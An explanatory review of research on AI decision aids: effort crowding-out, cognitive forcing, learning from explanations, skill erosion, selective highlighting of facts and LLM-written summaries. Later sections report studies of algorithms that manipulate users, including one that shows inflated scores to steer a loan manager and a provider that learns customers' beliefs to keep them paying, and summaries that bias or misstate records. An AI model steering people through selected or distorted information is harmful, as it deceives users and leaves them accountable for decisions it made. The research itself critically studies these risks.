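The software finds the severely ill patients the doctor used to miss, but the value of her decisions falls by 17.6% because mildly ill patients no longer get treatment. Her investigation was worth the effort only because it found both groups at once. She is better off, since the effort she saves outweighs the lost value of her decisions. Whether the change is harmful depends on how she uses the time she saves. If she spends it on other patients, the hospital may gain overall.

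"Not severe" describes the patient without naming an action, but it ends the investigation just as "don't treat" would. Replacing a recommendation with decision information doesn't prevent this problem. The problem arises when an output answers the question that made investigating worthwhile and leaves a less valuable one open. Chen and colleagues advise checking whether coarse recommendations, confidence flags and explanation summaries reduce follow-up tests and record reviews.

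Chen and colleagues prove that when only two states of the world are possible, free advice never lowers the quality of decisions, whatever the actions and payoffs, for the whole family of cost functions they study. There is then only one question to settle, so advice can't draw the investigation away from another. Free advice can't worsen the decisions of a judge who cares only whether a defendant will cause trouble, but it may worsen those of a judge who treats a missed hearing and a violent crime differently.

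Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt had proved a special case of this result in 2024, for two possibilities, two actions and equally bad mistakes. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied an earlier version of the trade-off, in which an organisation decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. If the organisation wants the person to put effort into learning about the options, it has more reason to let her decide and less reason to invest in a more reliable AI.

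Better software doesn't always reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers the quality of decisions, there is a series of increasingly informative outputs along which quality first falls and then rises. Software may be good enough to reduce the doctor's effort before it is good enough to make up for the loss. In their model, she understands the software perfectly, so the harm doesn't depend on bias or misplaced trust.

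### How much effort advice saves

The savings in time and effort vary widely across experiments. Loan specialists spent only 3 seconds less per application with a yes-or-no signal than with a full score. Chen and colleagues cite the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky as evidence that AI predictions can crowd out human effort. In clinical work, Sivaraman and colleagues point out that software which automates part of a decision saves time when people can rely on it and adds work when they can't. Doctors often complain that such software flags patients they already know about but offers little help with the complex cases, where they want it.

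In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both time and information gathering. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing among 31 funds. After a first round without AI, each participant used two GPT-4o assistants in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments on matters such as risk and overlap between funds, mostly without naming funds to buy.

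| | Assistant that recommends | Assistant that extends the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Funds inspected | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

Recommendations halved the time participants took, but almost all of the difference is the 8.4 minutes participants spent writing their plans. Participants also inspected fewer funds, which is better evidence that they looked for less information. They were nonetheless more confident, and that is a problem if the recommendations are poor.

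The evidence that the extending assistant led to better portfolios is weak. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, and results varied more between participants than between assistants. The recommending assistant did slightly better at balancing investments across industries. Satisfaction also depended on price movements the researchers had invented. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. Some used recommendations as a source of new ideas, which they were less likely to get from comments on their own plan.

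The extending assistant also differed from the other in two ways, by making people commit to a plan before they got help and by withholding the answer. Other experiments have tested these features separately.

### Making people decide first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people's quick judgments so that they think a decision through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with AI advice. In the first, people made a decision before they saw the advice and could then change their decision. In the second, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

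The 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of cases, and it explained its suggested replacements. Comparison groups saw the advice immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

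| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It didn't improve accuracy across all meals, so people must have used the AI's correct suggestions less. The averages imply that they were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. If people kept responding this way, forcing would improve accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 80% of the time.

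The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking. People also tended to like the more protective designs less. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, the benefit on meals where the AI was wrong was significant only for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*.

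Chen and colleagues' example of a doctor shows why deciding before seeing the software's result might help and how it could fail. If she investigated as thoroughly as she does without software, and saw the severity result only afterwards, she would treat every severe patient and still treat 44% of the mild ones. The value of her decisions would be 0.407, compared with 0.364 with no software and 0.300 with the result at the start. But if she knows that the software will later catch the severe cases, she gains nothing by finding them herself, and investigating the rest is not worth the effort. She would enter a quick first answer and wait for the result. Requiring people to decide first preserves their effort only if they have some other reason to take the first answer seriously, such as a supervisor who reviews it.

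### Learning from explanations alone

People may learn nothing from advice even when it improves their decisions. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with questions such as which of two meals contains more fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every participant answered three questions about each of eight facts, in mixed order. The first question about a fact measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

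Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who starts at 50% and rises to 67% has closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score, for a gain of 0.34. They compared each AI design with two that did not use AI. One told people only whether their answer was right, and the other also explained the fact after they had answered.

| AI design (participants) | Gain while helped | Later gain from AI | Later gain, told only right or wrong | Later gain, told the explanation afterwards |
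|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation (268) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people while the help was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than hearing whether they were right. The effect size was r = 0.23, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who already have the answer don't need to work through the reasons. People who read only that avocados are high in fat still have to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. Deciding before seeing the recommendation may not have taught people anything because they then just accepted or rejected it.

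Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment with about 300 new participants and found the same pattern. In the two samples combined, people with a high need for cognition gained 0.39 and the rest gained 0.26. No single experiment tested both explanations alone and a recommendation, so the comparison between them is indirect. The AI was also always right, and participants took the test minutes after the lesson.

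Later work with a fallible AI is less encouraging. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose exercises for fictional characters, with help from an AI that was right 71% of the time. They trained software to decide, for each question, whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, only an explanation, help on request, or nothing. They trained one version to promote correct answers and another to promote learning.

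In the first experiment, with 316 people, the learning version taught people low in need for cognition more than the accuracy version did, but not more than always showing a recommendation with an explanation (p = 0.80). In the second, with 964 people, the learning and accuracy versions taught about equally well. In the first experiment, explanations without a recommendation led to more over-reliance than the other kinds of help. Someone who works out a wrong answer from a misleading explanation may have no more reason to doubt it than someone who is shown it.

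A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning, either. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, gave 628 people a similar exercise task with seven options. All the AI groups saw a recommendation, but the explanations differed. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one compared that choice with the one a typical person would probably make. On five later questions without help, the results were:

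| Earlier support | Correct without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 47% |
| Own decision first, then contrastive explanation | 43% |

The contrastive and ordinary explanations differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the ordinary explanation was not significantly better than no AI. People who decided first learned more than people without AI, unlike in the nutrition experiment. Contrast alone can't explain this difference between the experiments, because Gajos and Mamykina's explanations also covered only the differences between the two meals. A comparison with the user's likely mistake may be more informative when there are seven exercises to choose from than when there are only two meals.

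### When teaching is worth the mistakes

A designer who wants people to learn may have to accept worse decisions at first. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which facts a person sees and leaves the prediction to her. Each fact i has a true weight a_i, and she gives it a weight h_i that may be wrong. If the facts are independent and on a common scale, and she is right about the average case, her expected squared error is the sum of

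- a_i² for every fact she doesn't see, and
- (a_i − h_i)² for every fact she sees.

Showing a decision-maker a fact helps only if any harm from misreading it is smaller than the harm from not having it. If she misreads it badly, she is worse off than if she had not seen it.

In the paper's two-fact example, the algorithm can show only one fact per case. Suppose a doctor predicts how severe an infection will become from the result of either a new blood test or a familiar throat culture. The blood test has a true weight of 1, but the doctor reads it backwards and gives it −0.5. The throat culture has a true weight of 0.4, and she gives it 0.75.

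For the first patient, showing the blood test gives an error of 0.4² + 1.5² = 2.41. Showing the culture gives 1² + 0.35² = 1.12, slightly less than the 1.16 she would get with neither. An algorithm that minimized only the current patient's error would always show the culture, and she would never learn to read the blood test.

Now let her learn from use, so that each time she sees a result, the gap between her weight and the true one halves:

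| Patient | Error with blood test | Error with throat culture | Running total, blood test | Running total, throat culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.12 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 3.13 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 3.43 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.63 | 4.16 |

The blood test is worse for the first patient and better for every later one, and by the fourth patient it has paid off in total. A designer who cares less about later patients can multiply each successive error by a further factor δ between 0 and 1. Noti and colleagues show that the blood test is the better choice once δ passes a switching point:

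δ* = (D − I) / (D − w²I).

Here I is the difference between the squared true weights, 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and D is the difference between the squared misreadings, 2.25 − 0.12 = 2.13. The share of her misreading that remains after each use is w. If she learns everything from one case, w is 0 and the switching point is about 0.6. It is 0.67 if the gap halves each time and 0.89 if only a tenth of it closes. If δ is the chance of another patient, these values correspond to about 2.5, 3 and 9 patients on average. Teaching therefore suits a doctor who will use the software for years, but not an emergency or a person who will use it once.

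Noti and colleagues prove that starting with the familiar culture and introducing the blood test later is never better than the best plan that shows the same facts from the start. Waiting doesn't make the blood test easier to learn, so it only postpones the benefit. This result assumes that practice with one fact doesn't help people learn to use another. It therefore doesn't apply to a medical school that teaches simple tests first because they make harder ones easier to understand. The model also assumes that people learn from use, which the nutrition experiments suggest may depend on how the software presents its help.

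### Does skill matter if the algorithm is better?

The algorithm in this model teaches the doctor only because she has to make the prediction herself. If it could recommend a prediction and she followed it, the error with the blood test would be 0.16 from the first patient. She would learn nothing, but her patients would be no worse off as long as the algorithm was available. On this view, losing the skill is like losing the ability to do long division by hand. AI has improved since most of these experiments, which strengthens the argument. With a 2026 model in place of GPT-4o, the best fact-checking design gave people only 14% of the statements to check.

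The argument is strongest where the human knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, as in the loan trial. It is weaker where the human contributes evidence she gathers herself. A doctor who can no longer examine patients can't supply the private information that made her worth consulting, even if the software never goes down. People also need skill to notice a wrong recommendation, as the participants who overruled bad advice about engineers did.

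Buçinca and colleagues, in their work on contrastive explanations, cite Rinta-Kahila's study of accountants who had used a fixed-asset management system for years. Their loss of skill became apparent only when the firm discontinued the system. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, a 2026 paper, models workers whose skill grows with effort. It shows that more AI assistance can lower long-run productivity, even if the AI is fully reliable, when the long-term loss of skill outweighs the immediate gain from the help.

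A more reliable algorithm reduces the need for a human fallback, but it also reduces the practice that keeps the fallback useful. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a less skilled worker who stays involved learns at a rate proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works, because she learns from the AI when it works and practises when it fails. If π rises from 90% to 99%, failures become ten times rarer and her learning becomes about nine times slower. Training on cases without AI could replace the lost practice, but decisions on those cases would be worse.

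*AI as Part of Self* (2026) partly accepts the argument that lost skills can be harmless. It warns against "unstructured delegation", where AI takes over the evaluation of cases and people's roles don't change to match. A hospital could instead let its doctors stop reading routine scans but still train them to check the software's output on unusual ones. None of the learning experiments tested such an arrangement or lasted long enough to show skills declining.

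Evidence of that kind is starting to come from practice. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) cites a report of lost skill among experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, after they routinely used AI. Endoscopy software typically marks suspicious spots on the screen without recommending a treatment, so giving people information, and not only recommendations, may erode their skill. The paper treats lost skill as a disadvantage that people face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it. A hospital that accepts the loss because its software is better today may find it hard to reverse the choice if the software later becomes worse or more expensive.

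## Choosing which facts to show

Endoscopy software that marks suspicious spots affects where the doctor looks and how she judges the unmarked tissue. Most information displays are selective, because people don't have time to read everything. Clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* took a median of seven minutes to read one simulated patient record, and a British general practitioner usually has ten minutes for a whole appointment. The choice of which facts to show can change the doctor's decision even if everything on the screen is true.

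Guo and Spiess model this choice as *highlighting*. The software has access to every feature of a case, such as each item in a patient's file, and shows the user at most k of them. It can't alter a feature or add a prediction. The user knows how common each feature is and which ones tend to occur together, so she can guess the features she isn't shown. She then makes the decision, and the software's designer wants the same outcome as she does.

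Her guesses depend on how she interprets the selection. A *naive* user takes the displayed features at face value and doesn't ask why the software picked them. A *sophisticated* user knows the selection rule and also draws conclusions from what is missing.

### What a blank screen means

Suppose software checks patients for ten independent warning signs, each present in 10% of patients. The screen has room for one. If a patient has any of the signs, the software shows the first of them on its list, and otherwise it shows nothing.

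About 35% of patients have no signs, and for them the software shows a blank screen. A sophisticated doctor infers from the blank screen that the patient has no signs, because the software would otherwise have shown one. A naive doctor learns nothing from it and still expects the patient to have one sign, the average across all patients.

The naive doctor is also too pessimistic when the software shows a sign. He gives each of the other nine signs a 10% chance, so he expects 1.9 signs in total, but patients with at least one sign have only 1.5 on average. Across all his patients, he expects an average of 1.6 signs per person, while the true average is 1. Everything on his screen is true, but he overestimates because he treats the signs he sees as a fair sample, when the software shows only signs that are present.

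He is still better off than with a display that shows everyone the same thing. The table uses Guo and Spiess's measure of loss, the squared gap between the doctor's guess and the truth, added up over the ten signs.

| What the screen shows | Naive doctor | Sophisticated doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whether the patient has one particular sign, the same for everyone | 0.81 | 0.81 |
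| The first sign the patient has, if any | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A designer could remove part of the naive doctor's error by replacing the blank screen with the words "no warning signs found".

### Designing for the wrong reader

A designer who knows that her users are sophisticated can convey more information through her choice of which feature to show. Suppose, adapting an abstract example from Guo and Spiess, that every loan applicant has either zero or nine missed payments and either zero or one earlier loans, with all four combinations equally likely. The software can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the number of earlier loans if the two numbers add up to an odd total, and the number of missed payments otherwise.

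| Missed payments | Earlier loans | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "0 missed payments" |
| 0 | 1 | "1 earlier loan" |
| 9 | 0 | "0 earlier loans" |
| 9 | 1 | "9 missed payments" |

The software shows each message for only one kind of applicant, so a sophisticated loan specialist can always work out both numbers. A naive specialist who reads "0 earlier loans" guesses 4.5 missed payments for someone who has 9. His average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the missed payments.

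The reverse mistake also does harm, because a display designed for naive users can keep sophisticated ones from learning much of what they otherwise could. But given the same display, a sophisticated user with correct beliefs does at least as well as a naive one. A designer who doesn't know which kind of user she has can therefore limit the harm by designing for the naive one.

That design is also easier to compute. For a sophisticated user, the meaning of a message depends on every case that could have produced it, so the designer has to sort all possible cases into groups at once. Guo and Spiess prove that this is NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes or no and the screen has room for only one. A fast general method for it would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which no one has found any.

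For a naive user, the software can treat each case separately. It tries every set of features that fits on the screen, works out what the user would conclude from each, and shows the best one. With 43 features, there are about 13,000 sets of up to three features and about 2.7 billion sets of up to ten. *Greedy selection* is a shortcut that picks the most helpful feature, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. It takes only 385 checks to choose ten features, but it can miss a pair of features that are useful only together.

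### When a true fact misleads

More information can't hurt a rational user on average, but a true fact can push someone towards the wrong answer in a particular case. Suppose a third of patients have infection A, a third have infection B and a third have neither. The screen has room for one test result.

If a patient has neither infection and the screen shows "no infection A", a naive doctor raises the chance of infection B from 33% to 50%. The loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.22 if the screen had shown nothing. The best software for him names the infection when there is one and otherwise shows nothing. A sophisticated doctor would infer from the blank screen that the patient has neither infection, and would make no error.

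Guo and Spiess looked for the same effect in survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Each simulated buyer sees some of a home's 43 features, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and naively estimates the others and the home's value. Half of the buyer's loss comes from errors about the value and half from errors about the features, scaled so that a buyer who sees nothing has a loss of 1.

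| Number of features shown | Same features for every home | Greedy selection for each home | Most unusual features of each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten features selected for each home cut the loss by 58% compared with showing a fixed set of ten, and also did better than showing all 43. When the software could stop adding features once another would do harm, it showed a median of 25 and the loss fell to 0.13. Guo and Spiess explain that features with little bearing on a home's value add noise to the buyer's estimate.

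Greedy selection also used information that real software would often lack. It picked features using each home's actual value, which the buyer was trying to estimate, so that the buyer's guesses came as close as possible to the truth. If a home was worth more than its features suggested, it could show the ones that made the home look expensive. When software helps a doctor, nobody knows in advance which patients will get worse. If the target had been the best prediction from the 43 features instead of the actual value, a buyer who saw all 43 would have made no error in this model, so no selection could have done better.

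The rule that picks a home's most unusual features doesn't use the home's value, and it did worse than the fixed set at every set size. But it also ignores how the features are related and how much each one matters, so the exercise can't show how much tailoring the choice to each home would help if the software had only a prediction to work with.

With three features selected greedily, sophisticated buyers had a slightly higher loss than naive ones on the real homes, 0.26 against 0.25. On new simulated homes that followed the statistical model exactly, sophisticated buyers did better, at 0.23 against 0.27. Drawing conclusions from which features are omitted requires an accurate picture of how homes vary, and the model only approximated the real homes.

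A trial with doctors also suggests that adding information isn't enough. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, randomly assigned 93 Norwegian physicians to one of three versions of a records tool. The physicians read three complex real cases and wrote a summary and a care plan for each, which the researchers scored against expert-written criteria. Access to notes from several sources instead of one raised scores by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 3.3). Adding summaries and visual displays to the same notes raised scores by another 6.5 points (3.2 to 9.8), and the physicians took no longer. Some of that gain may come from physicians reusing the tool's summaries in their own.

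### Designers with other aims

An estate agent could run the same greedy procedure with a different target and pick the ten features that make each home look most expensive. The buyer could check every feature and find it correct. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer can deceive people by leaving out what matters most.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who has several pieces of checkable evidence and must show exactly one. The receiver knows that the sender prefers a different action from the one he would choose. Suppose a real estate agent has the prices of nine comparable sales, which are normally distributed around a home's true value with a standard deviation of $10,000, and always shows the highest. A naive buyer would then overestimate the home's value by about $15,000 on average.

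A sophisticated buyer who knows that the agent shows the highest price subtracts $15,000 and is right on average. But her estimate has a standard deviation of about $6,000, compared with $4,100 if the agent had shown the middle sale, because the highest of nine prices is a less reliable guide than the middle one. To make the correction, she also has to know how many sales the agent chose from.

A designer who supplies a score or a recommendation has more freedom, because the user can't check it against the record. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) ask how far an algorithm could control a person's decisions through such advice alone. In one of their examples, a loan manager underrates high probabilities and treats an 80% chance of repayment as 67%. An algorithm that accounts for this can show 94%, and the manager will act as if the chance were 80%.

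The algorithm can learn how the manager responds from records of past decisions alone. In the paper's main example, records of a sufficiently varied set of applicants are enough if two of them looked the same to the manager but received different recommendations. This works even if all the earlier recommendations were honest. The algorithm cannot steer the manager to a decision he would never make, whatever it shows him. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the manager remains responsible for decisions that the designer has in effect made.

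This kind of control depends on the manager not noticing. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a loan officer wants to rate every applicant 10 points higher than the lender does. If she took exact scores at face value, the lender could lower each one by 10 to cancel out her generosity. Once she realised this, she would add the 10 points back, and the lender would lower the scores further. Xu and Dean show that when both sides anticipate each other's adjustments, the algorithm can credibly report only which broad range a score falls in.

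In this example, the most informative credible messages are "below 70" and "above 70". After "below 70", the officer assumes a score of 35 and gives a rating of 45. After "above 70", she assumes 85 and gives 95. The lender has no reason to misreport, since the true message leads to the rating closer to the one the lender wants. If the officer wanted to be only 5 points more generous than the lender, the algorithm could credibly report one of three ranges. If she wanted to be at least 25 points more generous, she would ignore the algorithm.

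This gives another reason for coarse categories besides human bias, since the officer in this example is fully rational but would not believe a finer score. She can trust a payslip or a bank statement whoever shows it to her. Guo and Spiess suggest that highlighting may therefore suit people who don't fully trust the designer. Xu and Dean's results also assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and everything the officer knows. An officer with private information would be harder to control.

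Designers can also learn what a user believes by watching what she does. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers a company that charges a business customer for each use of a language model. The company earns more if the customer continues, even when the model is unlikely to complete the task. Each time the customer continues or stops, the company learns whether the customer's confidence is above or below a certain level. The company can choose each level to halve the remaining range, so seven choices narrow a range of 100 percentage points to less than one.

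A customer who suspected that the company was learning her beliefs from her choices might choose against her immediate interest to mislead it. Li and Lin's algorithm waits before it uses each choice, so a customer who cares less about the future than the present gains little by misleading the company. They prove that the company's average earnings quickly approach what it could earn if it knew her beliefs from the start. The result is theoretical, but companies that provide AI systems observe repeated choices like these.

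### Which facts doctors used

Guo and Spiess did not test their model on people. The closest evidence on how experts respond to selected facts comes from the sepsis prototypes of Sivaraman and colleagues. After observing six intensive care teams, they asked 25 physicians near the end of their training to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult patients, three of them with an AI display. The displays contained different mixtures of facts, risk estimates, other doctors' choices and recommended plans.

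One display listed the features that made a patient unusual and those that made the patient typical. The researchers saw no sign that the typical features influenced anyone, but the unusual ones led physicians to re-examine the case. For one patient, the display listed a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who had no AI for this patient chose to give more than a litre.

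This fits Guo and Spiess's result that, when features are independent and yes-or-no, a naive user gains most from seeing the most surprising values. But the unusual fact prompted the physicians to investigate, and they concluded the opposite of what it suggested.

Designers may be able to influence a decision just by choosing which options to list. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, even if only as one option among several. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Of the six who saw no AI display, only one considered them. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 in a rough test).

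Physicians also reconsidered when they saw that few doctors had chosen their plan for similar patients. They were most interested in concrete evidence, which one called "true data", such as how similar patients fared under each treatment. They mainly wanted confirmation for decisions that guidelines already covered. Some preferred to see the unusual features only after forming their own impression.

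Sivaraman and colleagues showed which information changed how physicians reasoned, but they did not measure whether those changes improved decisions. Only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient, and most displays combined several kinds of information.

### Summaries written by language models

Many products now use a language model to summarise a record or a set of documents in a few sentences. A summary selects facts, as highlighting does, but the model also rewrites them. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a model can alter, omit or add information when it summarises, and that this can bias the reader.

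In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such summaries influence shoppers. Their 278 participants rated four products on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, and again after each of two more sources, an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The researchers reversed the judgments in Amazon's real summaries, so that a camera's autofocus was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other.

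On average, the summaries moved opinions of a product by 0.64 points in the direction they favoured. The size of the shift depended on what people had already read:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Positive summaries may have had less effect because the seller's description had already made a good impression. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and they outweighed the summary when the two conflicted. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate how much the summaries affect them. A shop that puts the reviews first would reduce the summary's effect without removing the summary.

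Summaries of search results have a similar but smaller effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. A summary that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and one that stressed harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Summaries that stressed harms had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle.

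In both experiments the researchers chose the slant. Summaries in everyday use can instead reduce the slant of the original text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles and found that they removed political bias and negative emotion far more often than they added them. Removing them also changes what readers take from an article, though many would consider this an improvement.

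In medicine, the main concern is accuracy. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on summaries produced by their hospital's record system. Most of the feedback was positive. Their complaints were more often about missing or confusing information than invented information. But one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the record said "moderate", an error that could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment.

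Clinicians also leave out facts when they summarize records. In a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which the language model had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the model's versions were less complete, about as correct and more concise. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the model's version 85% of the time and the physician's version 96% of the time. With the simulated patient records mentioned earlier, GPT-4 left out important information less often than clinicians did, although the clinicians' summaries scored slightly higher overall (7.4 out of 10, against 7.0). These studies graded only the summaries, so they don't show how often an error would change a decision.

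Some designs combine selection with rewriting. The system in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) first extracts the relevant passages from the notes of patients with heart failure, using a list of what matters for that disease, and then writes the summary from them. Guo and Spiess describe a stricter option, in which a language model may choose the facts but the screen shows them exactly as recorded. That would have kept "moderate" from becoming "severe", but it wouldn't prevent omissions, which the physicians reported more often than inventions.
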